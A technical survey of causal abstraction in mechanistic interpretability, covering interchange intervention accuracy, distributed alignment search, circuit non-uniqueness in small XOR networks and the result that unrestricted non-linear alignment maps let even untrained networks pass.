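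(That failure is the only one among the 16 possible swaps of the first hidden unit, so the wrong choice of coordinates still has an IIA of about 0.94. A network that always answered false would score 0.75.)

In general, the intervention replaces the layer's activations *h*(*b*) with

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I-P)\,R\,h(b) + P\,R\,h(s)\big)$$

where *R* is the rotation, *I* leaves a vector unchanged, and *P* keeps the coordinates assigned to the high-level variable and sets the rest to zero. The formula rotates both runs, takes the variable's coordinates from the source and all the others from the base, and rotates back. The rotation is thus the alignment map φ. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the same method with any invertible map in place of the rotation, and with a leftover part for activity that has no effect on behavior.

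The researchers freeze the network and use gradient descent to find an *R* that makes the network's outputs after swaps match the high-level model's predictions. Because *R* is chosen to produce the match that the claim predicts, a high score on the training pairs could be partly an artifact of the search.

In networks trained on the hierarchical equality task, DAS found a rotation of the first hidden layer with an IIA of up to 1.00 for the model with two equality variables. The best match from a brute-force search over groups of neurons scored 0.60, and the groups closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. An alternative model, which stores the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the last step, scored at most 0.55. These scores are from the best of three runs, on training data. The search alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the alternative model stayed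 near chance under the same conditions.

The same paper also shows that a perfect score can be misleading. BERT, trained on simpler inference questions, got an IIA of 1.00 for a high-level model with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But a second rotation could split the variable's coordinates into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than their relation. The first test couldn't detect this, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. The corresponding split failed in the equality networks, with scores of about 0.5.

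Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large enough random layer contains some directions that happen to change the output as the high-level model predicts, and non-linear alignment maps can exploit such coincidences much more than the linear maps in DAS can.

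### The search for an algorithm in Alpaca

With DAS, researchers must still choose how many coordinates to give each variable. For a layer with 1,024 coordinates, that could mean 1,024 separate searches. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns this number, and applied it to Alpaca's price questions. They drew the prices at random between $0.00 and $9.99 and kept the bounds $2.50 to $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. They searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and reported the best of three runs.

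| High-level model | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Checks both bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Distance from the midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca's accuracy on the task was 0.85. IIA can exceed accuracy because a swap sometimes turns a wrong answer into the right one. The boundary variables appeared in the activations just after the price, around layer 10, and later at the last token before the answer. Each took up only 5–10% of the coordinates.

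The strongest evidence in the study comes from reusing a rotation on new questions. The researchers trained the rotation on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where the IIA was 0.95. The IIA was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". They also searched for a rotation in an untrained network of the same size. The IIA there reached 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer (0.66), but fell to zero on all three transfer tests.

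The evidence is less convincing for 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong. The two-boundary model had an IIA of up to 0.71 on these, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the right answer. But these are yes-or-no questions, so when the high-level model predicts that a swap will change the right answer, the predicted answer is the wrong one Alpaca already gave. A swap with no effect then also counts as a success.

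### Graded faithfulness

None of the scores for Alpaca reaches 1, so the conclusions they support depend on how one interprets partial success. The 2025 theory of Geiger and colleagues defines faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation reflects the network's actual computation. Like the approximate criteria, it leaves open how to measure agreement between states, which distribution of interventions to use, and which statistic combines the results. IIA is the special case in which the measure checks whether the outputs are equal and the statistic is the mean.

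In one of their examples, the low-level model adds any two whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of 10. The state map seems meant to round every number down to a multiple of 10. If so, the high-level sum is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45% of random pairs. The average error is therefore 4.5, the share of wrong answers is 0.45, and the worst error is 10.

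Geiger and colleagues don't think one choice is right for every purpose. For safety, someone may need an account that is perfectly faithful on some kinds of input and care less about the rest.

### Combining several high-level models

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.7 could mean that a high-level model is right about most inputs and wrong about the others, or that it is misleading about all of them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) try to distinguish these cases by assigning different inputs to different high-level models.

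Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 1 to 4, swaps could isolate each of the three numbers, so the network hadn't yet added anything. By layer 11, only the total remained. In the layers between, the high-level model that adds the first two numbers first fitted better than those that start with another pair, but no informative model fitted fully. They concluded that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

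A combined model divides the inputs into groups and uses the variables of one high-level model in each group. Inputs that no informative model fits go to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. The strength of the combination is the share of inputs that escape this fate:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

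Strength trades off against faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial model always gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) but explains nothing. The method therefore sets a minimum IIA, then assigns as many inputs as it can to the informative models, using a greedy search that scores swaps between inputs in the same group.

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions made of two truth values, an "and" or "or", and optional negations. There were 64 inputs. With a required IIA of 1, no single model covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. With a required IIA of 0.8, both single and combined models covered all the inputs.

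The figure of 75% could arise even if the swapped activations had no effect. The 32 inputs on which a true-or-false variable is true would still form a perfect group, because the high-level model predicts no change for swaps among them. A second variable could account for half of the remaining 32 in the same way, for a total of 48 out of 64, or 75%. The combination with 88% does beat this baseline. The addition task is also less prone to this problem, since at most a tenth of its inputs share a value of any one number or of a sum of two. Requiring swaps that should change the answer, as the 2021 study did, would remove most of the doubt.

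A combined model is also hard to refute if its groups are just lists of inputs that happened to work, because the claim then predicts nothing about inputs outside the lists. A rule such as "the network adds the first two numbers first when the first number is at most 3" could be tested on new inputs.

### Pronouns in ten language models

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses these tools together to study how language models choose pronouns in short texts. In one text, a technician goes by "they", a customer then appears as "she", and the model has to fill in a pronoun for the technician. It could retrieve the pronoun given with the technician ("they"), repeat the latest pronoun ("she"), or follow the stereotype for the occupation ("he"). The researchers call these mechanisms group binding, recency and stereotype.

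They used Boundless DAS to look for each mechanism in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the best IIA was 1.00 for group binding, 1.00 for recency and 0.90 for stereotype. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74. A random guess among three pronouns would be right a third of the time. But the mechanisms often predict the same pronoun, so a rotation learned for one mechanism could score well by capturing another. The researchers therefore built three datasets of 14,400 examples, each designed to isolate one mechanism, and tested every learned rotation on all three.

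For Gemma, the rotation trained for recency scored 0.99 on the dataset that isolates recency, and 0.12 and 0.00 on the others. But on the dataset that isolates group binding, the rotation trained for group binding scored 0.51, while the one trained for stereotype scored 0.70. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that these two mechanisms overlap, so their evidence for three separate mechanisms is weaker than the recency scores suggest.

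Since no mechanism was sufficient alone, they fitted a weighted mixture of the three in ten models with up to 72 billion parameters, and report that it accounts for 91–99.5% of behavior. These percentages measure the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities of the three pronouns (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), not IIA, and they come from an experiment that swapped whole activation vectors without the learned rotations. Simpler predictions also score high. With the divergence measured in bits, giving each pronoun a probability of one third scores 0.54 even when the network is certain of its answer, and a mixture with only the stereotype term scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The full mixture predicts the models' choices well, but its score is little evidence that the models use all three mechanisms.

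## Small networks in which every candidate explanation was checked

Trinley and colleagues tested three mechanisms for choosing pronouns, but nobody knows how many others would have fitted the same language models equally well. In a small enough network, researchers can count the explanations that fit by checking every candidate. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute simple logical functions. Nearly every network had several explanations that met the usual criteria, and many had thousands.

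### The networks and the two search strategies

The main example is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and one output unit. Its 18 connections can be kept or removed in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all. With five units per layer, there are 40 connections and about a trillion combinations. So when the researchers compared networks of different sizes, they tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network, and their counts of circuits are therefore lower bounds.

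The first strategy, "where-then-what", begins with a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections. The researchers remove everything else and check whether the circuit still computes XOR. They then try to interpret each of its units as a logic gate, a function such as "and" that takes one or two bits and returns a single bit.

The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm, here a logical formula for XOR, and looks for units that encode the results of its intermediate steps. One such formula computes OR (at least one input is 1) and NAND (the inputs are not both 1), and outputs 1 if both are true. There are 56 formulas for XOR that are up to three operations deep, not counting reorderings. A mapping assigns each intermediate step to a group of units. If the groups in one successful mapping contain those in another, only one of the two counts.

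| What they counted | Condition for passing | First XOR network | Second XOR network | Average network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Gives the right answer on all validation data after everything else is removed | 85 | 59 | 52 |
| Interpretations per circuit | A threshold turns each unit's activations into 0s and 1s that match its gate on all validation data | 536 | 1,936 | 2,270 |
| Algorithms | Has at least one mapping that passes | 2 of the 2 tested | 4 of 56 | 2.7 |
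| Mappings, over all algorithms | IIA of 1 | 159 | 12 | 9.9 |

The last column covers networks with three units per hidden layer, each trained on a single logic gate without input noise. The first network, which the paper uses as its main illustration, has far more mappings than is typical. It has 159 mappings and 45,543 interpretations, for a total of 45,702 explanations. Méloux and colleagues consider most of these incompatible with one another, meaning that they propose different algorithms for the same behavior or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

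The interpretation counts are by far the largest, and they rest on the weakest condition, observational agreement. The researchers check an interpretation only by comparing activations with gates on ordinary inputs. Even the false claim that X2 carries Z meets this condition.

### Two interpretations of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in the second network. In two of them, the units in the second hidden layer, here called P and Q, have the following values:

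| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In one interpretation, the output unit computes "not P", and in the other it computes "Q and not P". Both give the correct output in every row, and they would differ only if P and Q were both 0, which no input produces. But they describe different mechanisms, because Q affects the output only in the second.

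An interchange intervention could show whether the output unit uses Q. One would run the network on an input with a single 1 and replace Q's activation with the one it has when both inputs are 1. The output should stay 1 if the output unit ignores Q and become 0 if it doesn't. The condition for interpretations does not require this test.

The 24 interpretations fall into six groups of four. Interpretations within a group assign the same 0s and 1s to every unit and differ only in what the gates would do with input combinations that never occur. The groups differ in where they put the thresholds. One unit in the first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a low threshold it is a NAND gate, and with a high threshold it is a NOR gate (true only if both inputs are 0). The unit seems to track how many inputs are 1, which no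 single logic gate can express. Much of this circuit's count of 24 therefore comes from the restriction to logic gates and the lack of interventions. The same two causes probably also inflate the much higher counts for other circuits.

### One algorithm in two places

The mappings have to pass a test with real interventions, and there are far fewer of them. Even so, only two of the four formulas that fit the second network are meaningfully different. One formula requires that the inputs are not both 1 and that at least one is. Another requires that the inputs are neither both 1 nor both 0. This is the first formula with its intermediate values negated, so the two predict the same output after every swap. The remaining two formulas form a pair of the same kind. Méloux and colleagues say they exclude variants that only negate gates, but the four formulas still include such variants.

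The list of 12 mappings also can't be entirely right. Suppose we run the network on 0 and 0, and overwrite one particular unit with its activation from a run on 0 and 1. Under one listed mapping, the output should become 1, and under another it should stay 0, yet both are reported to have an IIA of 1. The paper defines IIA with swaps of one variable at a time, but perhaps the researchers' code tested something weaker. The algorithm-first counts therefore deserve some caution.

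The main point still holds, because we can easily construct a network in which one algorithm passes the stated test in two places. The hidden units U and V are both 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. W is 1 minus the number of inputs that are 1. The network outputs 1 if U + V + W is at least 2.

| Inputs | U | V | W | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
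| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

One claim is that U carries OR, W carries NAND, and the output is 1 if both are true. Another is that V carries OR instead of U. Suppose the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (0, 1). Copying U from the source raises the sum to 2, so the network outputs 1. The algorithm also gives 1, since NAND is true of the base and OR is true of the source. Copying V has the same effect. The network's output matches the algorithm's for all 16 pairs of inputs, whether one copies U, V or W, so both claims have an IIA of 1.

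They can't both be complete accounts, though. The first claim gives V no role, but overwriting V alone can change the answer. Both claims would therefore fail constructive abstraction, which requires that overwriting a unit that a claim leaves out correspond to doing nothing in the algorithm. Swapping both of a claim's variables at once would also reveal the problem. If we copy U and W from the same source into the same base, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 and the output is 0, but the algorithm predicts 1.

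### Network size, training and task

Width had the largest effect on the counts. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

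Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The counts fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and didn't change significantly between four and six. The researchers had expected a decrease because they thought a network with more to do has to use its units more efficiently.

Training choices mattered less for the algorithm-first search. Training until the error was very small modestly reduced the number of algorithms, but not the number of mappings per algorithm. Noise in the training inputs changed neither, but it reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 and raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Making some inputs much more common than others in training produced more circuits but fewer interpretations of each.

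*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, also found that wider layers have significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits increased, so finding many circuits is poor evidence that there are many mechanisms.

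### Whether stricter conditions help

One objection is that the tests are too permissive, so the counts include many explanations that no careful researcher would defend. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* gives two ways to produce more circuits without changing anything of interest. One can change the coordinates of an intermediate variable and adjust the equations to match, or add a variable that has no effect on the output. Requiring the smallest circuit would exclude the variable with no effect, but finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable in general.

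Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough. In their experiments, this preference could not single out one explanation, and they question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected merely because it involves one more unit. They see more promise in a fuller use of causal abstraction, which requires an account of all the network's states, including those of the parts that an explanation leaves out. They did not count how many explanations would remain under this requirement.

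The blog series "Which Circuit is it?" applies stricter conditions to a small XOR network. Two circuits, numbered 34 and 44, matched the full network's outputs equally well, even with noisy or unusual inputs. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, interventions on units inside the circuits slightly favored circuit 34. Forcing extreme values on units outside the circuits disrupted the behavior that both were supposed to explain, so neither contained everything that affected it.

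The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, found a clearer difference between candidate circuits by testing how much the rest of the network contributes. A circuit is incomplete if the units outside it can restore the right answer by themselves, and it lacks independence if disturbing those units destroys the answer. Circuit 34 scored highest on both completeness and independence, but several versions of it, with the same units connected differently, still tied on every score. The stricter tests therefore ruled out some candidates without identifying a single circuit. These scores come from one network and only four inputs.

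### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers often write as though a behavior has a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues collect phrases such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit" from the literature, and they know of no work on circuits that states this assumption explicitly. They argue that whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. They regard the lack of a unique explanation as a problem when the aim is to understand how the network works.

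They also consider the possibility that no unique explanation can be found. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. The comparison fits the pairs of negated formulas well, since no experiment could separate those either, but it fits the other cases less well. The two interpretations of Q make different predictions, so a researcher who accepts both has not yet done the experiment that would separate them. Someone who relied on the claim about U to control the hand-written network, and so disabled only U, might be surprised to find that V also matters. Even for practical purposes, then, it helps to know which rival explanations remain and whether they would lead to different actions.

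### From small networks to large ones

Checking every candidate shows how many explanations of a given kind meet a given condition in each network. A single network with two incompatible explanations that both meet the condition disproves the assumption that only one explanation can meet it. These results can't show how often this happens in language models. The candidates were also limited to logic gates and formulas, so the search could not have found a better explanation of another kind, such as a unit that counts the 1s.

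Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks and tasks differ drastically from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these. But those last layers are only three units wide, so this extends the result mainly to more complex data rather than to larger computations. Their results on network width and number of tasks suggest opposite conclusions about language models, which are much wider than these networks but also perform many more tasks.

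In larger models, researchers can check every subset only within a small set of components that they select first. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tests all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-2 small. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in each of several cases, using three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions require two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Copying the neurons' activations from a question about the first step often made the model assign a higher probability to Simba than to Scar.

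Two subsets that shared no neurons could each cause such a change in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened less often when the model was confident in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. The subsets are different places to intervene, but the experiment gives no evidence that they belong to different algorithms.

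*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits in language models that perform well on the same task but share very few connections. It also reports a circuit with only three connections, none of which was individually indispensable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such circuits also work differently, using five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence by copying what had followed the same words earlier. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others.

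The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare words also succeeded. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method picks one of many equivalent circuits for the same computation. The same tests can detect a difference in computation, as they did in small networks trained to follow two different rules.

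That conclusion doesn't hold in every case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which builds on work by Méloux and colleagues, tested whether its alternative circuits could replace one another and found that they could not.

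## Untrained networks that pass when the map is unrestricted

The tests on small XOR networks still rejected most candidate algorithms, but they matched variables only to groups of units. Distributed alignment search allows more freedom because it first changes the coordinates with an alignment map φ. It uses rotations for φ, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel, NeurIPS 2025) examines the consequences of allowing any such function. In theory, every algorithm for a task then passes in almost any network that solves the task, and in practice some algorithms pass even in networks with random weights.

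### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, some invertible φ always gives an algorithm an IIA of exactly 1 over all inputs, not just a test sample. This φ gives each variable its own coordinate, as constructive abstraction requires. The theorem covers only values that some input produces, possibly after earlier swaps, so it applies to interchange interventions but not to arbitrary overwriting.

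| Assumption | When it holds |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite | True of text and digital images, but not of inputs made of arbitrary real numbers |
| Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer | Holds with probability 1 for transformers (the usual architecture of language models) with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Other networks can violate it |
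| In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output | Can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has a neuron for each variable, in an order that matches the algorithm, and at least one spare neuron per layer | Likely for a large network and a short algorithm |
| The network gives the right answer on every input | Fails for untrained networks and, strictly speaking, for most trained ones |

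The theorem's last assumption requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network, but the algorithm can reach them by any steps. The theorem is therefore narrower than the paper's abstract, which describes mapping any network to any algorithm.

The definitions don't rule out a strange φ. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* explains that an invertible recoding of a network's states is always an exact transformation of the network, and that one can combine it with any further exact transformation.

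### The proof idea in a network with sixteen states

A small example shows how the proof works. The task is XOR, with inputs *p* and *q*. The algorithm stores *p* in a variable Z and then outputs 1 if Z and *q* differ. The network instead works like a lookup table. Its one hidden layer has sixteen possible states, A to P. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce states A, B, C and D, and no input produces the other twelve. The rest of the network outputs 1 for states B, C and E to J, and 0 for the others.

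The map φ gives each state two labels, each naming an input. The first label is the coordinate that supposedly carries Z, and the second is the leftover coordinate. In an ordinary run both labels name the current input, so state A gets the labels 00 and 00. The first label identifies the whole input, so it determines *p*.

A swap takes the first label from the source and keeps the second label from the base. If the two inputs differ, the result is a pair of labels that no ordinary run produces. We can therefore assign it to any unused state, and we choose one where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction:

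| Base input | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | A, output 0 | K, output 0 | E, output 1 | F, output 1 |
| 01 | G, output 1 | B, output 1 | L, output 0 | M, output 0 |
| 10 | N, output 0 | O, output 0 | C, output 1 | H, output 1 |
| 11 | I, output 1 | J, output 1 | P, output 0 | D, output 0 |

Suppose the base is 00 and the source is 10. The algorithm takes Z = 1 from the source and *q* = 0 from the base, so it predicts 1. The swapped labels stand for state E, and the network also outputs 1. All sixteen swaps succeed, so the IIA is 1. A different φ would also give an IIA of 1 for an algorithm that stores *q* instead of *p*.

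In the general proof, φ rewrites the activations from each ordinary run so that every single coordinate identifies the input. One real number has room for this because the inputs form a list. Each mixed pattern that a swap creates then stands for some unused activations that lead to the desired output. The supply never runs out. If one pattern of activations clearly leads to an output, so do infinitely many patterns close to it, because the network is continuous. The proof repeats this layer by layer, and the spare coordinate keeps a record of the variables in earlier layers. (On a real computer the number of activation patterns is finite, so there have to be enough unused ones for each output, as there are in the example.)

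We had to know the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs to fill in the table in this example. The network only supplied states that produce each output. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

The fifth assumption matters very little for the swaps. Suppose we break the network so that it also outputs 0 in states B and C. It then outputs 0 for every input and is right on only half of them. All twelve swaps between different inputs still succeed, because they use the states E to P. Only two of the sixteen swaps fail, and both use the same input as base and source. A test that pairs only different inputs would therefore give an IIA of 1 for a network that can't do the task.

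When the assumptions hold and φ may be any invertible map, some choice of φ passes, so swaps cannot refute a claim of implementation. A low score means only that the search didn't find such a φ.

### Experiments on small networks

The theorem leaves open whether anyone could find such a map in practice. To test this, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of φ. The first is the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search picks which ones to swap. The second is orthogonal maps, which are rotations and reflections. The third and most flexible is a reversible network, a neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output. Its power grows with its depth and width. They trained each map on one set of swaps and, unless noted otherwise, measured IIA on another.

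The networks trained on the hierarchical equality task had three layers of 16 units and were more than 99% accurate. The IIA of the algorithm with two equality variables depended on the map. With orthogonal maps, it fell substantially in the third layer, which could suggest that the network uses these variables early and has merged them by the end. With a ten-layer reversible network as φ, it was nearly perfect in every layer.

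They then applied the same test to networks with random weights. In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. Simpler maps did worse at first and caught up as the networks learned the task.

For one algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, even in trained networks. This algorithm copies the first of the four objects into a variable and does everything else in a single last step. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the networks no longer encoded the first object, which would violate the second assumption. They ran 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. But activations can be very close together when the inputs have the same values for both equality variables. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the activations for two such inputs was about 0.0003,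 compared with 0.015 for inputs with different values. A map for the first-object algorithm therefore has to separate activations that are almost identical.

The reversible network apparently lacked the capacity for this. When trained on 1.28 million pairs, its IIA did not exceed 0.55 on those pairs. When trained on only 1,000, its IIA exceeded 0.99 on them, which is consistent with the theorem but is memorization. So a test that uses a map of limited size can still reject an algorithm. The rejection reflects something about how the tested network arranges its activations, but it doesn't prove that no map would work.

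The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task was to decide whether objects 3 and 4 match and at least one of two other pairs also matches. One algorithm, "And-Or", computes this directly. Another, "And-Or-And", checks for each of the other pairs whether it and objects 3 and 4 both match, then whether either check succeeded. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the variables of And-Or-And in chosen second-layer neurons, and others to store those of And-Or.

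In the And-Or-And networks, orthogonal maps gave the And-Or-And algorithm a nearly perfect IIA in the second layer and gave And-Or about 0.75. In the And-Or networks, they gave And-Or a nearly perfect score and And-Or-And about 0.65. Reversible maps gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores in both kinds of network, so those scores did not show which algorithm a network implemented.

### Experiments on language models

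The larger experiments use Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released versions saved during training. The task is indirect object identification, in which a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If the two texts differ in this variable, a swap should make the model choose the other name in the base text.

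Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Those with 31 and 70 million did not. With a reversible map on the middle layer, IIA was nevertheless perfect in untrained models of every size. (It was somewhat lower in the two small models after training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which makes information harder to reach.)

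For the model with 410 million parameters, they followed the scores through training. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly the same, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Lower at first, eventually perfect |
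| Orthogonal map | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy and comes close to perfect only at the end |

The sixteen-state example helps explain the high score before training. Even when both texts name the giver in the same position, so the algorithm predicts no change, the swap creates a mixture of activations that neither text produces. The map can assign this mixture to activations that lead to the right name, even though the model would only guess on its own.

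Such maps can be hard to find. For the untrained model with 31 million parameters, training the map made no progress between steps 4,000 and 6,000, and then the error suddenly dropped. One of five versions of the largest model, which started from different random weights, never got a good score even with a complex map, although it had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not trained that map well enough.

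### Generalization to new inputs

One reply is that the theorem guarantees that a map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from a sample or that a learned map will work on other inputs. In the sixteen-state network, knowing some of the table's entries doesn't help predict the others. A map that captures the network's own computation should work better on new inputs.

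In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues used new test sentences that reused names from training. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, the reversible map was still perfect and the orthogonal map reasonably good. This is the clearest separation between trained and untrained models in the paper, though it comes from one model, one layer and one task. It agrees with the result from Alpaca, where a rotation learned on an untrained network failed completely on new versions of the question.

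The small networks show why testing on new inputs is not enough by itself. In the equality task the objects are random vectors, so nearly every test pair contains objects that the map was not trained on. The untrained networks still scored over 80%, which memorizing pairs can't explain. More likely, the reversible network learned to compare the objects itself, using the untrained network's activations as a scrambled copy of the input. A map that has learned to solve the task will generalize as well as any other solution. With enough names and a large enough map, the same might happen in the language task.

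Good performance on new inputs also doesn't prove that an abstraction will hold on inputs that haven't been tested. A discussion under the blog post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* starts with a model for which an abstraction holds on inputs 1 to *n*, then replaces the model's output on every later input with one fixed value, chosen to contradict the abstraction's prediction for input *n* + 1. The abstraction still holds on every tested input but fails on the next one. To infer anything about untested inputs, a researcher has to assume that the network doesn't behave like this.

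### Linear maps and the assumption behind them

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Two results favor this restriction. In the Pythia experiment, the orthogonal map's score followed the model's ability, and in the And-Or experiments, it identified the algorithm that the researchers had trained into the network. But the And-Or training had placed each variable in its own neurons, so a linear map was bound to succeed. That result shows that linear maps work when the encoding is linear, but it doesn't show what encodings ordinary training produces.

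The restriction to linear maps relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network encodes each concept in a linear subspace of its activations, such as a line or a plane. A rotation can isolate such a subspace. The identity map relies on the stronger view that individual neurons encode the concepts. Neither view follows from the definition of causal abstraction or from the nature of neural networks, since networks compute non-linear functions.

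The linear representation hypothesis has known exceptions. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, whose activations resemble the layers of an onion. A vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its size encodes the symbol's position. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can give each position its own coordinates. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, although some features need several dimensions. The days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle, but a rotation can isolate the plane containing it, so the example fits a version of the hypothesis that allows more than one dimension.

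Theory doesn't guarantee linear representations in general either. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how they develop in simple networks and finds that the outcome depends on the function each unit applies. The result can be close to that of a purely linear network with a smooth function called erf, but dramatically different with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. One commenter on another blog post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, considers it wishful to hope that whatever is non-linear won't matter.

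A failed test with linear maps therefore counts only against the claim that the network implements the algorithm with linearly encoded variables, and only if the search was thorough. The network might still use the same variables in another form. In the second And-Or experiment that Sutter and colleagues ran, on networks with ordinary training, the orthogonal map's score for And-Or-And rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while reversible maps still fitted almost perfectly. The networks might have moved from a linear encoding to a non-linear one, or they might have dropped the algorithm and the reversible map might have supplied it. The scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

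Sutter and colleagues are somewhat drawn to the linear hypothesis because linear scores follow the model's performance, but they say they cannot support this intuition with a formal argument. They also note that the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even an orthogonal map may learn part of the task.

### Reporting complexity beside accuracy

If no class of maps is clearly right, researchers can still report how complex a map they needed. In the Pythia experiment, the trained and untrained models would look the same if judged only by their scores with the eight-layer map. But the map needed for a perfect score becomes simpler as training proceeds, so its complexity distinguishes the two models.

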